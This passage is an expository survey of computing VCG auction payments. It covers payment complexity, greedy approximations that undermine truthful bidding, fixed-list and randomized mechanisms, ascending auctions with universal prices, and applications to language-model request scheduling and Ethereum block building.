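The clock auction was cheaper and more than a thousand times faster, but its outcome was modestly less efficient. A national simulation took about six processor-hours. Nobody could compute the best possible national result, so it is unknown how close the simulation came. The simulations also assumed that every station had a different owner and bid honestly. In some markets, though, investors had bought several stations, and such an owner might raise the price of one by withholding another.

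The FCC did use VCG payments in the later assignment stage, but some of the problems there were as small as the one near DeKalb and Kenosha, where three companies divided seven blocks.

### When payments are harder to compute than the allocation

In the incentive auction, both the allocation and the payments were too hard to compute exactly. Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, ask whether payments can be hard to compute when the allocation is easy. They measure difficulty by the number of bits the participants must communicate. Fadel and Segal had shown in 2009 that computing the outcome together with payments that make honesty optimal requires at most exponentially more communication than computing the outcome alone. Dobzinski and Ron prove that the increase can be exponential.

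Their first example has two participants, Alice and Bob. Alice's private information is a single number. Bob doesn't care about the outcome, but his private information selects a table that assigns an outcome to each number Alice might report. Finding the outcome is easy, since Alice can announce her number and Bob can look up the outcome in his table. Alice's payment, however, depends on what she would have received for every lower number, just as bidder 1's payment in the envelope formula depends on the whole path from zero to its true value. Each possible table leads to a different payment, and there are so many tables that if the outcome takes about k bits to communicate, the payment takes at least 2^k bits to write down.

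Dobzinski and Ron designed this rule to demonstrate the gap, and they acknowledge that it is "not a very natural" one. They extend it to an auction of identical items that maximizes total value, so the gap can also arise under an efficient rule. But this auction, too, allows only specially chosen values.

Unlike in these cases, computing VCG payments with unrestricted values multiplies the communication by at most roughly w + 1, where w is the number of winners. Any procedure that finds the best allocation for all possible values can be run again for each winner i with i's values set to zero, which finds the best allocation for everyone else. The bidders can then report what their bundles are worth, which gives V(N without i). The example with the bid of 100 for ABC is consistent with this bound, because that auction was an easy case for a procedure that must also handle hard ones. When the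 possible values are restricted, the argument can fail, because a procedure designed for them may not work for a bidder with values of zero, or the values may be too long to write down.

Random payments can avoid the extra work of computing exact payments when a bidder cares only about its average payment. Suppose bidder 1 bids 14 for AB. The auctioneer draws a number at random between 0 and 14 and checks whether bidder 1 would have won with that bid. If so, bidder 1 pays nothing, and if not, it pays 14. It would have lost with any bid below 11, so it pays 14 with probability 11/14, or 11 on average. The auctioneer has to test only one alternative bid instead of finding bidder 1's lowest winning bid. Dobzinski and Ron prove that methods of this kind keep payments easy to compute whenever a single number describes each bidder's values or the set of possible values is convex.

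### Where structure makes payments cheap

An auction is easy to solve if every bid is for one or two items, because the auctioneer only has to decide which items to pair, and fast methods exist for that. Allowing bundles of three makes the problem NP-hard again.

The auctioneer can also solve the problem quickly if the items form a line and every bid is for neighboring items, as in the four-bidder auction, where the bundles are AB, C, A and BC. The best total is 5 for A alone and 14 for A and B. The auctioneer can then add the bid of 6 for C to the 14, for a total of 20, or the bid of 12 for BC to the 5, for a total of 17. Removing a bidder leaves the items in the same line, so solving the problem again is just as quick. Conitzer cites similar methods for items arranged in a tree or a circle. A seller could accept only bids that fit such a pattern, but bidders who wanted other bundles, such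 as AC, could then not bid for them.

Computing exact payments can also take little communication when few bidders compete for each item. In *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2026) study auctions in which only two bidders are interested in each item. Such an auction can be drawn as a graph, with bidders as points and each item as a line between its two bidders. If the graph is a tree, with no loops, the auctioneer can compute exact VCG outcomes with little communication. This no longer holds for graphs only slightly more complicated than trees.

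### Pricing priority for language-model requests

Harris and colleagues designed an auction for faster service from a language model. Its structure makes both the order of service and the payments easy to compute. Requests that begin with the same text form a group, which the company serves without interruption. A group may contain smaller groups that share even more text. The company can choose only the order of the groups, and the order of the smaller groups and single requests within them.

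The best order puts the group with the highest average bid first. If groups A and B are neighbors, putting A ahead of B moves each of A's requests up by the number of requests in B, so the gain is A's total bids times B's size. Putting B ahead gains B's total bids times A's size. The first gain is larger exactly when A has the higher average bid.

Suppose there are four requests. Two concern the same long document and have bids of 8 and 2. The other two have bids of 4 and 3 and share no text with any other request. The two requests about the same document have an average bid of 5, so the company serves the requests in the order 8, 2, 4, 3. With four requests, each place in the order is worth a third of the bid.

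To find what the user who bid 8 should pay, set that bid to zero. The pair's average falls to 1, and three things change:

- The request with a bid of 4 overtakes the pair. It moves up two places, for a gain of 2 × 4 = 8, while the request with a bid of 2 moves down one place, for a loss of 2. The net gain is 6.
- The request with a bid of 3 also overtakes the pair, for a net gain of 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.
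- Within the pair, the request with a bid of 2 moves ahead of the one whose bid is now zero, for a gain of 2.

The gains add up to 12. Each place is worth a third of the bid, so the payment is 12 ÷ 3 = 4.

The algorithm repeats this calculation for every user. The groups are already in order of average bid, so a binary search quickly finds the last group that would overtake. Running totals of the bids and the number of requests then give the combined gain without a separate calculation for each group. The algorithm only needs to look at the groups that contain the user's own requests. It doesn't work out the full order of service that would result without the user's bids, because the payment depends only on that order's total value.

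If each user has one request, rerunning the whole auction for every user takes time that grows with the square of the number of requests. The faster algorithm's running time grows almost in proportion to the total length of the requests. In a test with 1,024 requests, it computed all the payments in 34 milliseconds, while rerunning the auction for every user took 370 milliseconds, and the results matched to within a trillionth. Rerunning the auction would still have been practical at this size, since the model took several minutes to serve the requests, but the difference in running time would grow with larger batches.

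Harris and colleagues also measured how well the auction allocates priority. They ran a model with 32 billion parameters on one graphics processor, using real test questions and invented bids, which they assumed were honest. When users' values were unrelated, the auction produced 12% to 18.6% more total value than an order that kept the groups together but ignored bids. When only one group had bids above zero, it produced up to 100% more. The average wait for a response to begin hardly changed.

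Keeping groups together can put lower bids ahead of higher ones. In the example, the request with a bid of 2 goes ahead of those with bids of 4 and 3. In the tests, the auction achieved about 80% of the value achieved by ordering by bids alone. But when requests shared very long texts, ordering by bids alone increased the average wait from 46 seconds to 559 seconds.

The auction always achieves at least half the value of the best unrestricted order. Reversing any permitted order keeps the groups together, and each request's priorities in the two orders add up to 1. The total values of the two orders therefore add up to the sum of all the bids, so at least one of them achieves at least half of that sum, and no order can achieve more than the whole sum.

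## Why approximate winner selection breaks truthfulness

An auctioneer who cannot solve the winner determination problem exactly may use a fast method that usually gets close, and put its results into the payment formula. Honest bidding is then no longer a dominant strategy, and an honest bidder can lose money.

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham show this with two items, a and b, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. Red bids 10 for a, Green bids 19 for a and b together, and Blue bids 8 for b. The auctioneer uses their greedy method, here ranking the bids by amount per item. Red is first with 10 per item, Green is second with 9.5 and Blue is third with 8. The auctioneer accepts Red's bid, skips Green's because Red has already won a, and accepts Blue's. The accepted bids total 18, which is 1 less than Green's bid alone.

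To find Red's payment, the auctioneer removes Red's bid and runs the greedy method again. Green now ranks first and wins both items, for a total of 19. Blue's accepted bid was 8, so Red pays 19 − 8 = 11 for an item worth 10. Red's discount is 18 − 19 = −1. With exact winner selection, discounts are never negative, but a greedy method can find a higher total after a bidder is removed.

If Red bids 9 instead, Green moves to the top of the list and wins both items. Red pays nothing, so lying saves it 1.

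### Why bidders lie to help the algorithm

Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, explain what goes wrong. The proof for exact payments showed that a bidder's payoff is

[v_i(S_i) + (others' accepted bids)] − V(N without i).

When a heuristic chooses the winners and computes V(N without i), the bidder still cannot affect the last term and still wants the sum in brackets to be as large as possible. But an honest bid no longer guarantees the largest sum. The sum is 10 + 8 = 18 when Red bids honestly and 0 + 19 = 19 when Red bids 9.

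A bidder can therefore gain only if a false bid leads the algorithm to an allocation with a higher total of its own true value and the others' bids. Its gain is at most the best possible total minus the total the algorithm finds when the bidder is honest. For Red, this limit is 19 − 18 = 1, which is what Red gains by bidding 9.

An error in V(N without i) changes what bidder i pays but gives i no reason to lie. In the auction of A, B and C, a greedy method charged bidder 2 nothing for C, when the correct payment was 3. But the method still chose the right winners, so no bidder could have gained by changing only its own bid.

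Lies meant to help can make the outcome worse when several bidders tell them at once. Nisan and Ronen imagine a faulty algorithm that sells a single item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid just below Alice. Neither has a dominant strategy, and the item may go to Carol.

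### Choosing from a fixed list of allocations

An auctioneer can save time and keep truthful bidding optimal by considering only a limited list of the possible allocations. The auctioneer must fix the list before seeing any bids, and then find the exact best allocation on it. Computer scientists call such a method maximal-in-range.

The proof is nearly the same as for exact payments. The auctioneer calculates V(N without i) as the highest total that the other bidders' bids reach on the list, so bidder i cannot change it. If bidder i is honest, the auctioneer picks the allocation on the list with the largest sum in brackets, and lying cannot increase that sum because the auctioneer still picks from the same list. An honest bidder also never loses money, because the allocation that is best for the others is still on the list when bidder i takes part.

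The list must not depend on the bids, because a bidder could then lie to get a better allocation onto it.

The simplest list contains only the allocations that give everything to one bidder. In the auction of A, B and C, bidder 1 bids 14 for AB, bidder 2 bids 6 for C, bidder 3 bids 5 for A and bidder 4 bids 12 for BC. If the auctioneer sells all three items as one lot, bidder 1 wins and pays 12, the next-highest bid. The total value is 14 instead of 20.

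Selling all m items as one lot always achieves at least 1/m of the best total value. The best allocation has at most m winners, so at least one winner contributes 1/m or more of that total, and that bidder would value the whole lot at least as much as the items it won.

A longer list can give a higher total. If the auctioneer keeps B and C together but allows A to be sold separately, bidders 3 and 4 win with a total of 17. If it keeps A and B together instead, bidders 1 and 2 win with the full 20. But the auctioneer has to choose the groupings without knowing which will suit the bidders, and a list with many groupings takes longer to search.

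*Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) works out the best possible trade-off between communication and approximation. Its design divides the m items into k chunks in many different ways and gives each bidder one or more chunks from one of these divisions. With enough random divisions, for any k items there is probably one that puts each of them in a different chunk. The auctioneer can therefore allocate the k most important items well, which achieves on the order of k/m of the best total value.

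If communication is polynomial in m, this design guarantees a fraction on the order of (log m)/m. Qiu and Weinberg prove that no fixed list can improve on this by more than a constant factor. An auctioneer who could rely on honest bids could guarantee about 1/√m. For 1,024 items, ignoring constant factors, the two fractions are about 1/102 and 1/32.

Fixed lists work much better when the items are identical. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) cites a method by Dobzinski and Nisan that guarantees half the best total, and a randomized method by Dobzinski and Dughmi that comes as close to the best total as the auctioneer likes.

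### A fixed list for blockchain blocks

*Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Ethereum, a blockchain that can add a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. Traders called searchers bid to have their transactions included, and a transaction's value can depend on which others come before it. Suppose searcher A bids 40 to go first or 100 to go later, and searcher B bids 50 to go first or 80 to go later. The best block puts B first, for a total of 150. If A's bids were zero, the best total would be 80, so A pays 80 − 50 = 30. By the same calculation, B pays 100 − 100 = 0.

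A real block may have hundreds of candidate transactions, far too many to try in every order. Boost+ sorts them into groups that use the same stored data. It tries every order for groups of seven or fewer transactions. For larger groups, it looks for shortcuts. For example, if only one of several competing transactions can succeed, it compares them one by one. If no shortcut applies, it picks seven transactions without looking at their bids and tries every order of those. The bids therefore don't affect which blocks it considers, and honest bidding is a dominant strategy for searchers.

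Zhang and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 past blocks against three existing algorithms, which use bids to decide what to consider. It built the most valuable block 53.2% of the time, and its median shortfall in the other cases was 8.6%. But among blocks worth more than 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), it was best only about 5% of the time. These blocks often have large groups, and the method leaves out many profitable transactions by picking only seven.

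To recover some of this value, Boost+ lets outside companies submit block-building algorithms, and uses an outside block if the company bids more than the standard block is worth. But the outside algorithms may use the bids to decide which blocks to consider, and then honesty remains a dominant strategy only for searchers whose transactions do not interact with anyone else's. Searchers can also split their transactions among several false names to pay less, as in other VCG auctions.

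### Why VCG payments require a fixed list

In the greedy example, one bidder's lie was enough to reach the better allocation. With another heuristic, several bidders might have to lie at once. Nisan and Ronen prove that if bidders may have any values, a heuristic with VCG payments is truthful only if it always picks the best of all the allocations it ever produces, apart from cases with exact ties. Any other heuristic sometimes gives a single bidder a reason to lie.

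To see why, suppose that honesty is always optimal and that the algorithm picks allocation y when the bidders' values are w. Suppose also that when their values are v, y is the best of all the allocations the algorithm ever produces. The proof shows that the algorithm must pick y in that case too:

1. Define a third set of values, z. These are the same as v, except that each bidder has an enormous value for any bundle that includes everything y gives it.
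2. Start with w and change the bidders' values to z, one bidder at a time. The algorithm must keep picking y. If it switched to another allocation when a bidder's values changed, that bidder would have had a reason to lie either before or after the change.
3. Start with z and change the values to v, one bidder at a time. At each stage, y is still the best allocation the algorithm ever produces. The bidder whose values have just changed could still get y by reporting its old ones, and it would do so if the algorithm now picked anything worse. The algorithm must therefore keep picking y until all the values are v.

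Nisan and Ronen also prove that any truthful auction of this kind that does not always find the best allocation will sometimes deny an item to the only bidder who wants it. Such an auction's list must omit at least one allocation. Suppose each bidder wants only the bundle that the missing allocation would give it. No two bidders want the same item, so this allocation would satisfy everyone, but the auctioneer cannot choose it. At least one bidder therefore fails to get an item that nobody else wants.

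Selling A, B and C as one lot has this flaw. Without bidder 4, bidder 1 would have won the whole lot, even though only bidder 2 would have wanted C.

The results are worse for a buyer who wants to complete a task at the lowest cost, such as buying network links to broadcast a message. Nisan and Ronen show that if the selection method sometimes misses the cheapest set of links, VCG payments can be truthful only if the method sometimes chooses a set that costs arbitrarily more. They start with a case in which the method misses the cheapest set and raise the cost of every link outside that set. If the method then switched to the cheapest set, a seller could have gained by exaggerating its costs in the original case. The method must therefore keep choosing a more expensive set, however high the other links' costs rise.

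*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) proves that the limit of about (log m)/m applies whatever the payment rule, provided that the auction uses no randomness, honesty is a dominant strategy, participation is voluntary, the seller never pays bidders, and communication stays manageable.

Requiring a dominant strategy matters here because bidders with too many values to list have to answer questions in turn. Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, give an example of a second-price auction in which one bidder bids first. The second bidder plans to bid 20 if the first bids more than 5, and 2 otherwise. If the first bidder values the item at 10, it should bid 5 and win at a price of 2, because it would lose by bidding 10. Honesty is then only an ex post equilibrium, which relies on the other bidder being honest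 too. Nobody has proved a limit comparable to Qiu's for auctions that need only this weaker property.

When the items are substitutes for every bidder, exact VCG needs only manageable communication and makes honesty an ex post equilibrium. But Qiu also finds that if honesty must be a dominant strategy, the fraction of the best total value that a deterministic auction can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows.

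### Different payments for bidders who want one bundle

If each bidder wants only one bundle, the auctioneer can keep the greedy method and change the payments. Lehmann and colleagues charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. In the example with Red, Green and Blue, Red has to outbid Green's 9.5 per item, so it pays 9.5 and gains 0.5. Blue would have won with any bid, so it pays nothing.

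This rule makes honesty a dominant strategy because raising a bid or asking for fewer items never turns a winning bid into a losing one. A winner cannot change its price by changing the amount it bids. Asking for extra items never lowers the price, and a bundle that lacks an item the bidder needs is worthless to it.

The greedy method guarantees 1/√m of the best total when it divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in it. To see why, suppose there are 100 items and the auctioneer accepts a bid of 40 for four of them, which has a ratio of 20. This bid can block at most four bids from the best allocation, one for each of its items, and none of them has a ratio above 20. Their total is greatest if each is for 25 items and worth 20 × 5 = 100. The blocked bids therefore total at most 400, or ten times the accepted bid.

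The seller may collect more or less in a greedy auction, which ranks bids by amount per item, than under exact VCG. Suppose one bidder offers 20 for a and b together, another offers 9 for a, and a third offers 1 for b. The greedy auction charges the winner 18, while VCG charges 10. If the bids are instead 37 for the pair, 20 for a and 18 for b, the greedy auction collects 18.5 and VCG collects 36.

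Wanting only one bundle is a demanding condition, though Lehmann and colleagues report that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand came close to meeting it. If even one bidder would accept either of two bundles, there may be no payment rule that makes the greedy method truthful. Suppose Red bids 10 for a, and Green wants either b alone, which it values at less than 10, or both items. The greedy method gives Green both items if it bids more than 20 for the pair, and only b if it bids less.

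The extra charge for getting both items cannot depend on Green's bids, because Green would then choose whichever bids made the charge lowest. If Green values the pair at just over 20 and b at just under 10, the extra charge must be no more than about 10, or Green would understate the pair's value. If Green values the pair at just under 20 and b at almost nothing, the extra charge must be at least about 20, or Green would exaggerate the pair's value. No charge meets both conditions.

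### Lotteries over allocations

Lavi and Swamy allow bidders to want several bundles but choose the winners partly by chance. Their method has four steps:

1. Solve the winner determination problem as though the auctioneer could accept fractions of bids, and calculate VCG payments for that solution. Computers can often do this quickly and exactly, so honesty is optimal in this imaginary auction.
2. Divide every bidder's share and payment by the same number, α. This number must be at least as large as the ratio of the best total with fractions to the best total without them can ever be.
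3. Find a lottery over ordinary allocations in which each bidder's chance of winning a bundle equals its reduced share.
4. Draw one allocation, and charge the winners so that each bidder's average payment equals its reduced payment.

Suppose three bidders offer 5 for AB, 4 for AC and 3 for BC. Any two of these bundles overlap, so only one bid can be accepted in full and the best total is 5. Accepting half of every bid raises the total to 6, with VCG payments of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. For these three bundles, allowing fractions never raises the best total by more than half, so α is 1.5. Dividing the half shares by α gives each bidder a one-third chance of winning. The winner pays 1 for AB, 2 for AC or 1 for BC, and the expected total value is 4.

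Honesty maximizes each bidder's expected payoff because that payoff is the bidder's payoff in the imaginary auction divided by 1.5. In combinatorial auctions, α is on the order of √m, so the average total is at least about 1/√m of the best total. No fast method can offer a better guarantee, even with honest bidders. The average total comes close to the best if there are enough copies of every item.

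The lottery wastes value even in easy cases. If the first bidder offered 10 for AB, the imaginary auction would accept its whole bid, but the bidder would win only two-thirds of the time, and otherwise nobody would get anything. A bidder who dislikes risk may also have a reason to lie, because honesty maximizes only its average payoff. If bidders have too many values to list and must answer questions instead, honesty is only an ex post equilibrium.

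Finding the lottery can also be slow. Lavi and Swamy use the ellipsoid method, which is unlikely to be efficient in practice, according to *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Elbassioni, Mehlhorn and Ramezani, 2016). That paper replaces it with a simpler and usually faster method, which slightly weakens the guarantees of value and truthfulness.

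### Letting bidders appeal

Nisan and Ronen's "second-chance mechanism" lets bidders help the algorithm without lying. Each bidder submits its values and a short program, called an appeal, that suggests different bids for the algorithm to try. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original bids and on every suggestion, picks the result with the highest total value according to the original bids, and uses it to calculate VCG payments.

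In the greedy example, Red could bid its true value of 10 and submit an appeal asking the auctioneer to try 9 instead. The auctioneer would then find the allocation worth 19 and give both items to Green. Red would pay nothing instead of losing 1.

If every bidder is honest, the result is at least as good as the one the algorithm finds on its own. Nisan and Ronen argue that a bidder who knows of a profitable lie should bid honestly and use its appeal to test the lie, since the auctioneer will use the suggestion only if it raises the total value. This assumes that the bidder has studied only the algorithm, not its rivals' appeals, and that the time limit for running appeals is long enough. A bidder who could predict those appeals might still gain by misreporting its values to make them work better, so honesty is not a dominant strategy in the usual sense.

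In a second version, the auctioneer also tries setting each bidder's bids to zero in turn, so that honest bidders never lose money. This step would have found Green's bid of 19 without an appeal.

### Limiting the gain from lying

A seller may accept some dishonesty if bidders have little to gain from it. No bidder can gain more by lying than the difference between the best possible total value and the total value the algorithm finds, but even a small percentage error in the total can be large compared with one winner's bid.

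Similar limits apply when the auctioneer must estimate participants' values or costs. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a system that learns people's costs from their feedback and uses the estimates to choose an allocation and set VCG payments. It proves that, with high probability, a person's gain from dishonest feedback is at most a bound on the learning error.

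The gain from lying can also depend heavily on the payment rule. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) tests an auction that uses random samples from an image-generating model to choose a banner. VCG payments were faster to compute than payments based on how each advertiser's result changes with its bid, but they let advertisers gain about ten times as much from lying, relative to their payoffs.

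*Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions* (Sanghvi and Parkes, 2004) proposes two changes to the winner-selection algorithm, meant to make profitable lies hard to find. They apply when every bidder wants only one bundle. After choosing the winners, the auctioneer also accepts any remaining bids that are compatible with them. Then, if a single losing bid is higher than the sum of the accepted bids, the auctioneer accepts that bid alone. In the greedy example, the second change would give both items to Green.

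With these changes, finding a profitable lie is NP-hard even for a bidder who knows all the other bids. Anyone with a fast method for finding such lies could use it to solve the winner determination problem. But NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, and Nisan and Ronen point out that profitable lies may still be easy to find in typical auctions.

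## Discounts from final prices in ascending auctions

A delivery company that bids for a bundle of packages has to plan a route to find out what the bundle is worth. Planning even one route well can be hard, and a sealed-bid auction may require the company to plan one for every possible bundle. Parkes uses this example in *An Iterative Generalized Vickrey Auction* to explain why sealed bids may require too much work from bidders, and he proposes an ascending auction instead. In each round, the auctioneer announces prices, and bidders name only the bundles they would most like to buy at those prices.

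VCG payments often depend on only part of what bidders know. In another of Parkes's examples, three bidders value an item at 16, 10 and 4. To sell it to the first bidder for 10, the auctioneer needs to know that the first value is at least 10, the second is exactly 10 and the third is at most 10. An ordinary ascending auction reveals this without revealing that the first value is 16. With bundles, it is harder to tell when the prices have revealed enough. If bidders may have any values, every procedure needs a huge amount of communication in some auctions, but many auctions need much less.

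### Equilibrium prices with and without each bidder

Let p_i(S) be the price of bundle S to bidder i. Prices may differ between bidders, and a bundle's price need not equal the sum of its items' prices. Prices and an allocation form a competitive equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- Each bidder gets a bundle with the highest possible v_i(S) − p_i(S), or gets nothing if no bundle would give it a positive payoff.
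- No other allocation would bring the seller more money at these prices.

The allocation is then efficient, because its total value is the seller's revenue plus the bidders' payoffs, and no other allocation could increase the revenue or any bidder's payoff at the same prices.

Universal competitive equilibrium prices are equilibrium prices for the full auction and for every auction with one bidder missing. The allocation may change when a bidder is missing, but the prices must stay the same.

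Mishra and Parkes prove that an auctioneer who knows only the equilibrium prices and the allocation can work out the VCG payments if and only if the prices are universal. Let R(N) be the most the seller could collect at the final prices, and R(N without i) the most it could collect without bidder i. Winner i then pays

p_i(S_i) − [R(N) − R(N without i)].

The amount in brackets is the discount from the final price. This discount equals the bidder's marginal contribution to the seller's maximum revenue at the final prices.

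Suppose bidder 1 values a single item at 10 and bidder 2 values it at 8. Bidder 2's price must be 8. At a lower price, bidder 2 would want the item but lose it to bidder 1. At a higher price, bidder 2 would refuse to buy it if bidder 1 were absent. Bidder 1's price can be anything from 8 to 10.

| Price to bidder 1 | Price to bidder 2 | R(N) | R(N without 1) | Discount | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
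| 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The payment is 8 in every row. The proof that this always works takes four steps:

1. With everyone present, V(N) equals R(N) plus all the bidders' payoffs at the final prices.
2. Without bidder i, V(N without i) equals R(N without i) plus the other bidders' payoffs. These are the same as in step 1, because the prices are the same.
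3. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that bidder i's Vickrey discount equals R(N) − R(N without i) plus its own payoff, v_i(S_i) − p_i(S_i).
4. Subtracting this Vickrey discount from v_i(S_i) leaves the payment formula above.

The discount from the final price is therefore smaller than the Vickrey discount whenever the winner's final price is below its value. In the middle row, bidder 1's Vickrey discount of 2 is the sum of a price discount of 1 and a profit of 1 at the price of 9.

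A common price of 9 shows why the prices must be universal. It is an equilibrium price for the full auction, since bidder 1 wants to buy at that price and bidder 2 does not. But the auctioneer knows only that bidder 2's value is at most 9. Bidder 1 should pay 8 if that value is 8 and 3 if it is 3, and the price of 9 is consistent with both.

### An auction round by round

Parkes could only conjecture that his first design always reached the VCG payments. Parkes and Ungar (2002), in *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction*, proved it for a later one, iBundle Extend and Adjust. Mishra and Parkes describe a simpler version, for values that are whole numbers:

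1. Start every price at zero. In each round, each bidder names all the bundles that would give it the highest payoff at its current prices.
2. Choose a group of bidders, either everyone or everyone but one. Find the allocation that brings in the most money from that group, giving each bidder one of the bundles it named or nothing. If there is a tie, leave out as few bidders as possible.
3. If a bidder in the group still wants to buy but gets nothing, raise its price by 1 for every bundle it named.
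4. Stop when no group has a bidder who is left out. Give the items to the winners from the full group and subtract their discounts.

In Mishra and Parkes's example, bidder 1 values A at 3 and has no use for B. Bidder 2 values B at 6 and has no use for A. Bidder 3 values B at 2 and both items together at 4, but has no use for A alone. The auctioneer starts with all three bidders.

| Round | Group | Bidder 1's price for A | Bidder 2's price for B | Bidder 3's prices for B and AB | Best allocation | Left out |
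|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | A to 1, B to 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 | AB to 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | A to 1, B to 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 and 2 | A to 1, B to 2 | 3 |
| 5 | Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 and 3 | AB to 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | Everyone | 2 | 2 | 1 and 3 | A to 1, B to 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 and 4 | A to 1, B to 2 | Nobody |
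| 7 | Without 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 4 | AB to 3 | 2 |
| 8 | Without 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 and 4 | AB to 3 | 2 |
| 9 | Without 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 | B to 2 | Nobody |

Bidder 3 asks only for AB at first. By round 4, AB costs it 2 and B costs nothing, so each would give it a payoff of 2, and it asks for either. In round 7, its prices have reached its values, and it is willing to receive nothing. The prices are then in equilibrium for the full auction, but not for the auction without bidder 1. There, the seller would prefer to sell AB to bidder 3 for 4, although bidder 2 still wants B at 2. The auctioneer therefore raises bidder 2's price twice more.

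At the final prices, the seller could collect 2 + 4 = 6 from the full group. Without bidder 1 it could collect 4. Without bidder 2 it could also collect 4, by selling A to bidder 1 for 2 and B to bidder 3 for 2. Both winners therefore get a discount of 2, so bidder 1 pays nothing and bidder 2 pays 2. A sealed-bid VCG auction gives the same payments. V(N) is 9 and falls to 6 without bidder 1 and 5 without bidder 2, so bidder 1 pays 3 − 3 = 0 and bidder 2 pays 6 − 4 = 2.

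If the auction had stopped in round 7, the seller's maximum revenue would have been 4 with or without any one bidder, so no bidder would have received a discount. Bidder 1 would have paid 2 instead of nothing.

Mishra and Parkes point out that the auctioneer can also show bidders their discounts during the auction. The discounts can go down as well as up. In this example, each winner's discount would be 1 in round 6, 0 in round 7 and 2 at the end.

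### The link to linear programming

Every linear program has a dual, and solving one helps to solve the other. In winner determination, the dual problem is to find prices that minimize the sum of the seller's maximum revenue and the bidders' maximum payoffs. At any prices, this sum is at least V(N), because the efficient allocation produces revenue and payoffs that add up to V(N).

If the original program has a whole-number solution, the smallest possible sum is V(N), and the prices that achieve it are the competitive equilibrium prices. A program that accepts fractions of bids may not have such a solution. Parkes and Ungar therefore use a larger program, due to Bikhchandani and Ostroy, with a variable for every complete allocation. A mix of complete allocations is never worth more than the best one, so this program always has a whole-number solution. It is far too large to write out for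 most auctions, but the auctioneer doesn't need to, because the auctioneer can tell from the bidders' answers which prices need to rise.

In the example, prices start at zero, so the sum of payoffs and revenue is 3 + 6 + 4 = 13. Over the first seven rounds, the sum is 13, 13, 12, 11, 11, 10 and 9, which is V(N). It never increases, because raising some bidders' prices by 1 lowers each of their payoffs by 1 and raises revenue by at most the total they lose. Without bidder 1, the sum is 8 in round 7, 7 in round 8 and 6 in round 9, which is V(N without 1).

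The rounds correspond to steps of an algorithm for solving the dual, so the size of each price rise limits the error. Parkes and Ungar prove that if bidders answer honestly, the allocation's total value falls short of the maximum by at most three times the price increment, multiplied by the number of items or bidders, whichever is smaller. With 10 items, 20 bidders and an increment of $1,000, the loss is at most $30,000.

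### How much the bidders reveal

When the auction ends in round 9, the auctioneer knows only that A is worth at least 2 to bidder 1 and B at least 4 to bidder 2, not that the true values are 3 and 6. Lahaie and Lubin give a similar case, a spectrum example of Ausubel's in which one company wins three licences that it values at 339. It pays 225, a discount from its final price of 255, and the seller never learns that the company's value is 84 above the final price.

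Two winners have to reveal their full values whenever each would lose without the other. In the four-bidder auction of A, B and C, bidder 1 wins AB, so its price cannot be above its value of 14. But if bidder 2 were missing, bidder 1 would lose, and it would be content with nothing only if its price were at least 14. The price must therefore be exactly 14. By the same reasoning, bidder 2's price for C must be 6, bidder 3's price for A must be 5 and bidder 4's price for BC must be 12. The final prices equal the sealed bids, and the winners' discounts of 3 each equal their Vickrey discounts.

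More competition can reduce what winners reveal about their values. In an example from Parkes and Ungar, bidder 1 values A at 30, bidder 2 values B at 40, and bidder 3 values B at 20 and the pair at 40. With price steps of 5, the auction takes 19 rounds, and bidder 2's price rises to its full value of 40 before a discount of 20. If two more bidders join, one valuing A at 25 and the other valuing B at 25, the auction takes 12 rounds. Both winners' prices stop at 30, and each pays 25 after a discount of 5.

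The second auction is shorter because its VCG outcome is in the core. Mishra and Parkes prove that whenever this holds, the first equilibrium prices such an auction reaches are already universal.

### Simpler prices for identical units

A separate price for every bidder and every bundle is a lot to announce. Lahaie and Lubin show how to build universal prices from a simpler set of equilibrium prices, such as one price per unit. They make a copy of the dual program for the full auction and for each auction with one bidder missing, then link the copies. To set a bidder's price for a bundle, they take the bundle's price in each auction that includes the bidder, add a suitable fixed amount to each, and choose the lowest result. The method works whenever the original program has a whole-number solution for each of these auctions.

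In one example, three bidders compete for four identical units. Bidder 1 values successive units at 8, 5, 4 and 2, bidder 2 at 7, 3, 2 and 0, and bidder 3 at 6, 1, 0 and 0. The table shows the smallest number of units that would satisfy each bidder as the price rises.

| Price per unit | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 | Demand now matches supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Without bidder 1 |
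| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Without bidder 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Without bidder 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | With everyone |

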